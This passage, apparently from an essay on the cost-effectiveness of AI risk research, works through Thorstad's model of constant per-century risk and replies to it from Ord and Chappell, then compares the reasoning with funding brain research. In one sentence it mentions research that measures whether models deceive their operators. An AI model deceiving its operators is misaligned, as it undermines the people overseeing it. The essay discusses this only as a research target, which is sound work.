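*v*(1 − *p*) + *v*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *p* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. If AI risk research cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves later risks unchanged, the future is worth 0.82*v*/0.2, or 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of one century's value. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, whatever *p* is. Even a project that made this century completely safe would gain only one century's value, because every later century would be as dangerous as before.

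This result is awkward for people who argue for AI risk research on the grounds that extinction is likely, because the more dangerous they think every century is, the shorter the future they can expect to save.

Defenders usually reply that the danger won't stay high. Toby Ord, among others, thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. The future is then worth 0.8*v*/0.0001, or 8,000*v*, and cutting this century's risk to 18% adds 200*v*, which is 2,000 times the gain in Thorstad's model. AI might produce this pattern if people have to solve the control problem only once and controlled AI then helps them prevent pandemics and wars. Thorstad replies that the later risk has to fall very far and stay low, and he sees no good reason to expect that.

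Richard Chappell, who argued with Bouchard about insurance, has defended high stakes on another ground. Even someone who finds the safe future unlikely can rarely rule it out, and a small chance of it is enough. With a 1% chance of the safe future and a 99% chance that Thorstad's model is right, the expected gain is:

0.01 × 200*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v* ≈ 2.1*v*

About 95% of this total comes from the possibility assigned a 1% chance. Chappell is right that people need to be very confident to dismiss that possibility. But the total depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which.

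Some small probabilities are worth acting on. The chance of dying on a short car journey is about one in several million, but it is still sensible to wear a seat belt. If 1,000 researchers each reduce a risk by one in a million, together they may reduce it by one in a thousand, a worthwhile reduction that would be lost if each of them disregarded their own effect. With AI, however, the probabilities are guesses. Safety engineers can count deaths in millions of car journeys with and without seat belts. AI risk researchers can measure whether a method makes a model less likely to deceive its operators, but they can't yet measure how much this changes the chance of extinction.

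Thorstad's argument about later centuries doesn't affect the value of saving people who are alive now. If doubling AI risk research reduced the chance of a catastrophe by one in 1,000, it would still save an expected 8 million of them. But his criticism removes trillions of future people from the sum, so supporters have to argue that their research reduces the chance by something like one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, rather than one in a trillion.

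Advocates of brain research can use the same shortcut. A map of a vole's reward circuits has a tiny chance of showing engineers how to make every later AI care about people, and Poggio hopes that a science of intelligence would speed up all other sciences. Either benefit could be multiplied by the same trillions of lives. A donor who considers this reasoning for AI safety therefore has to consider it for brain research too, and can't reject it for one while relying on it to fund the other.
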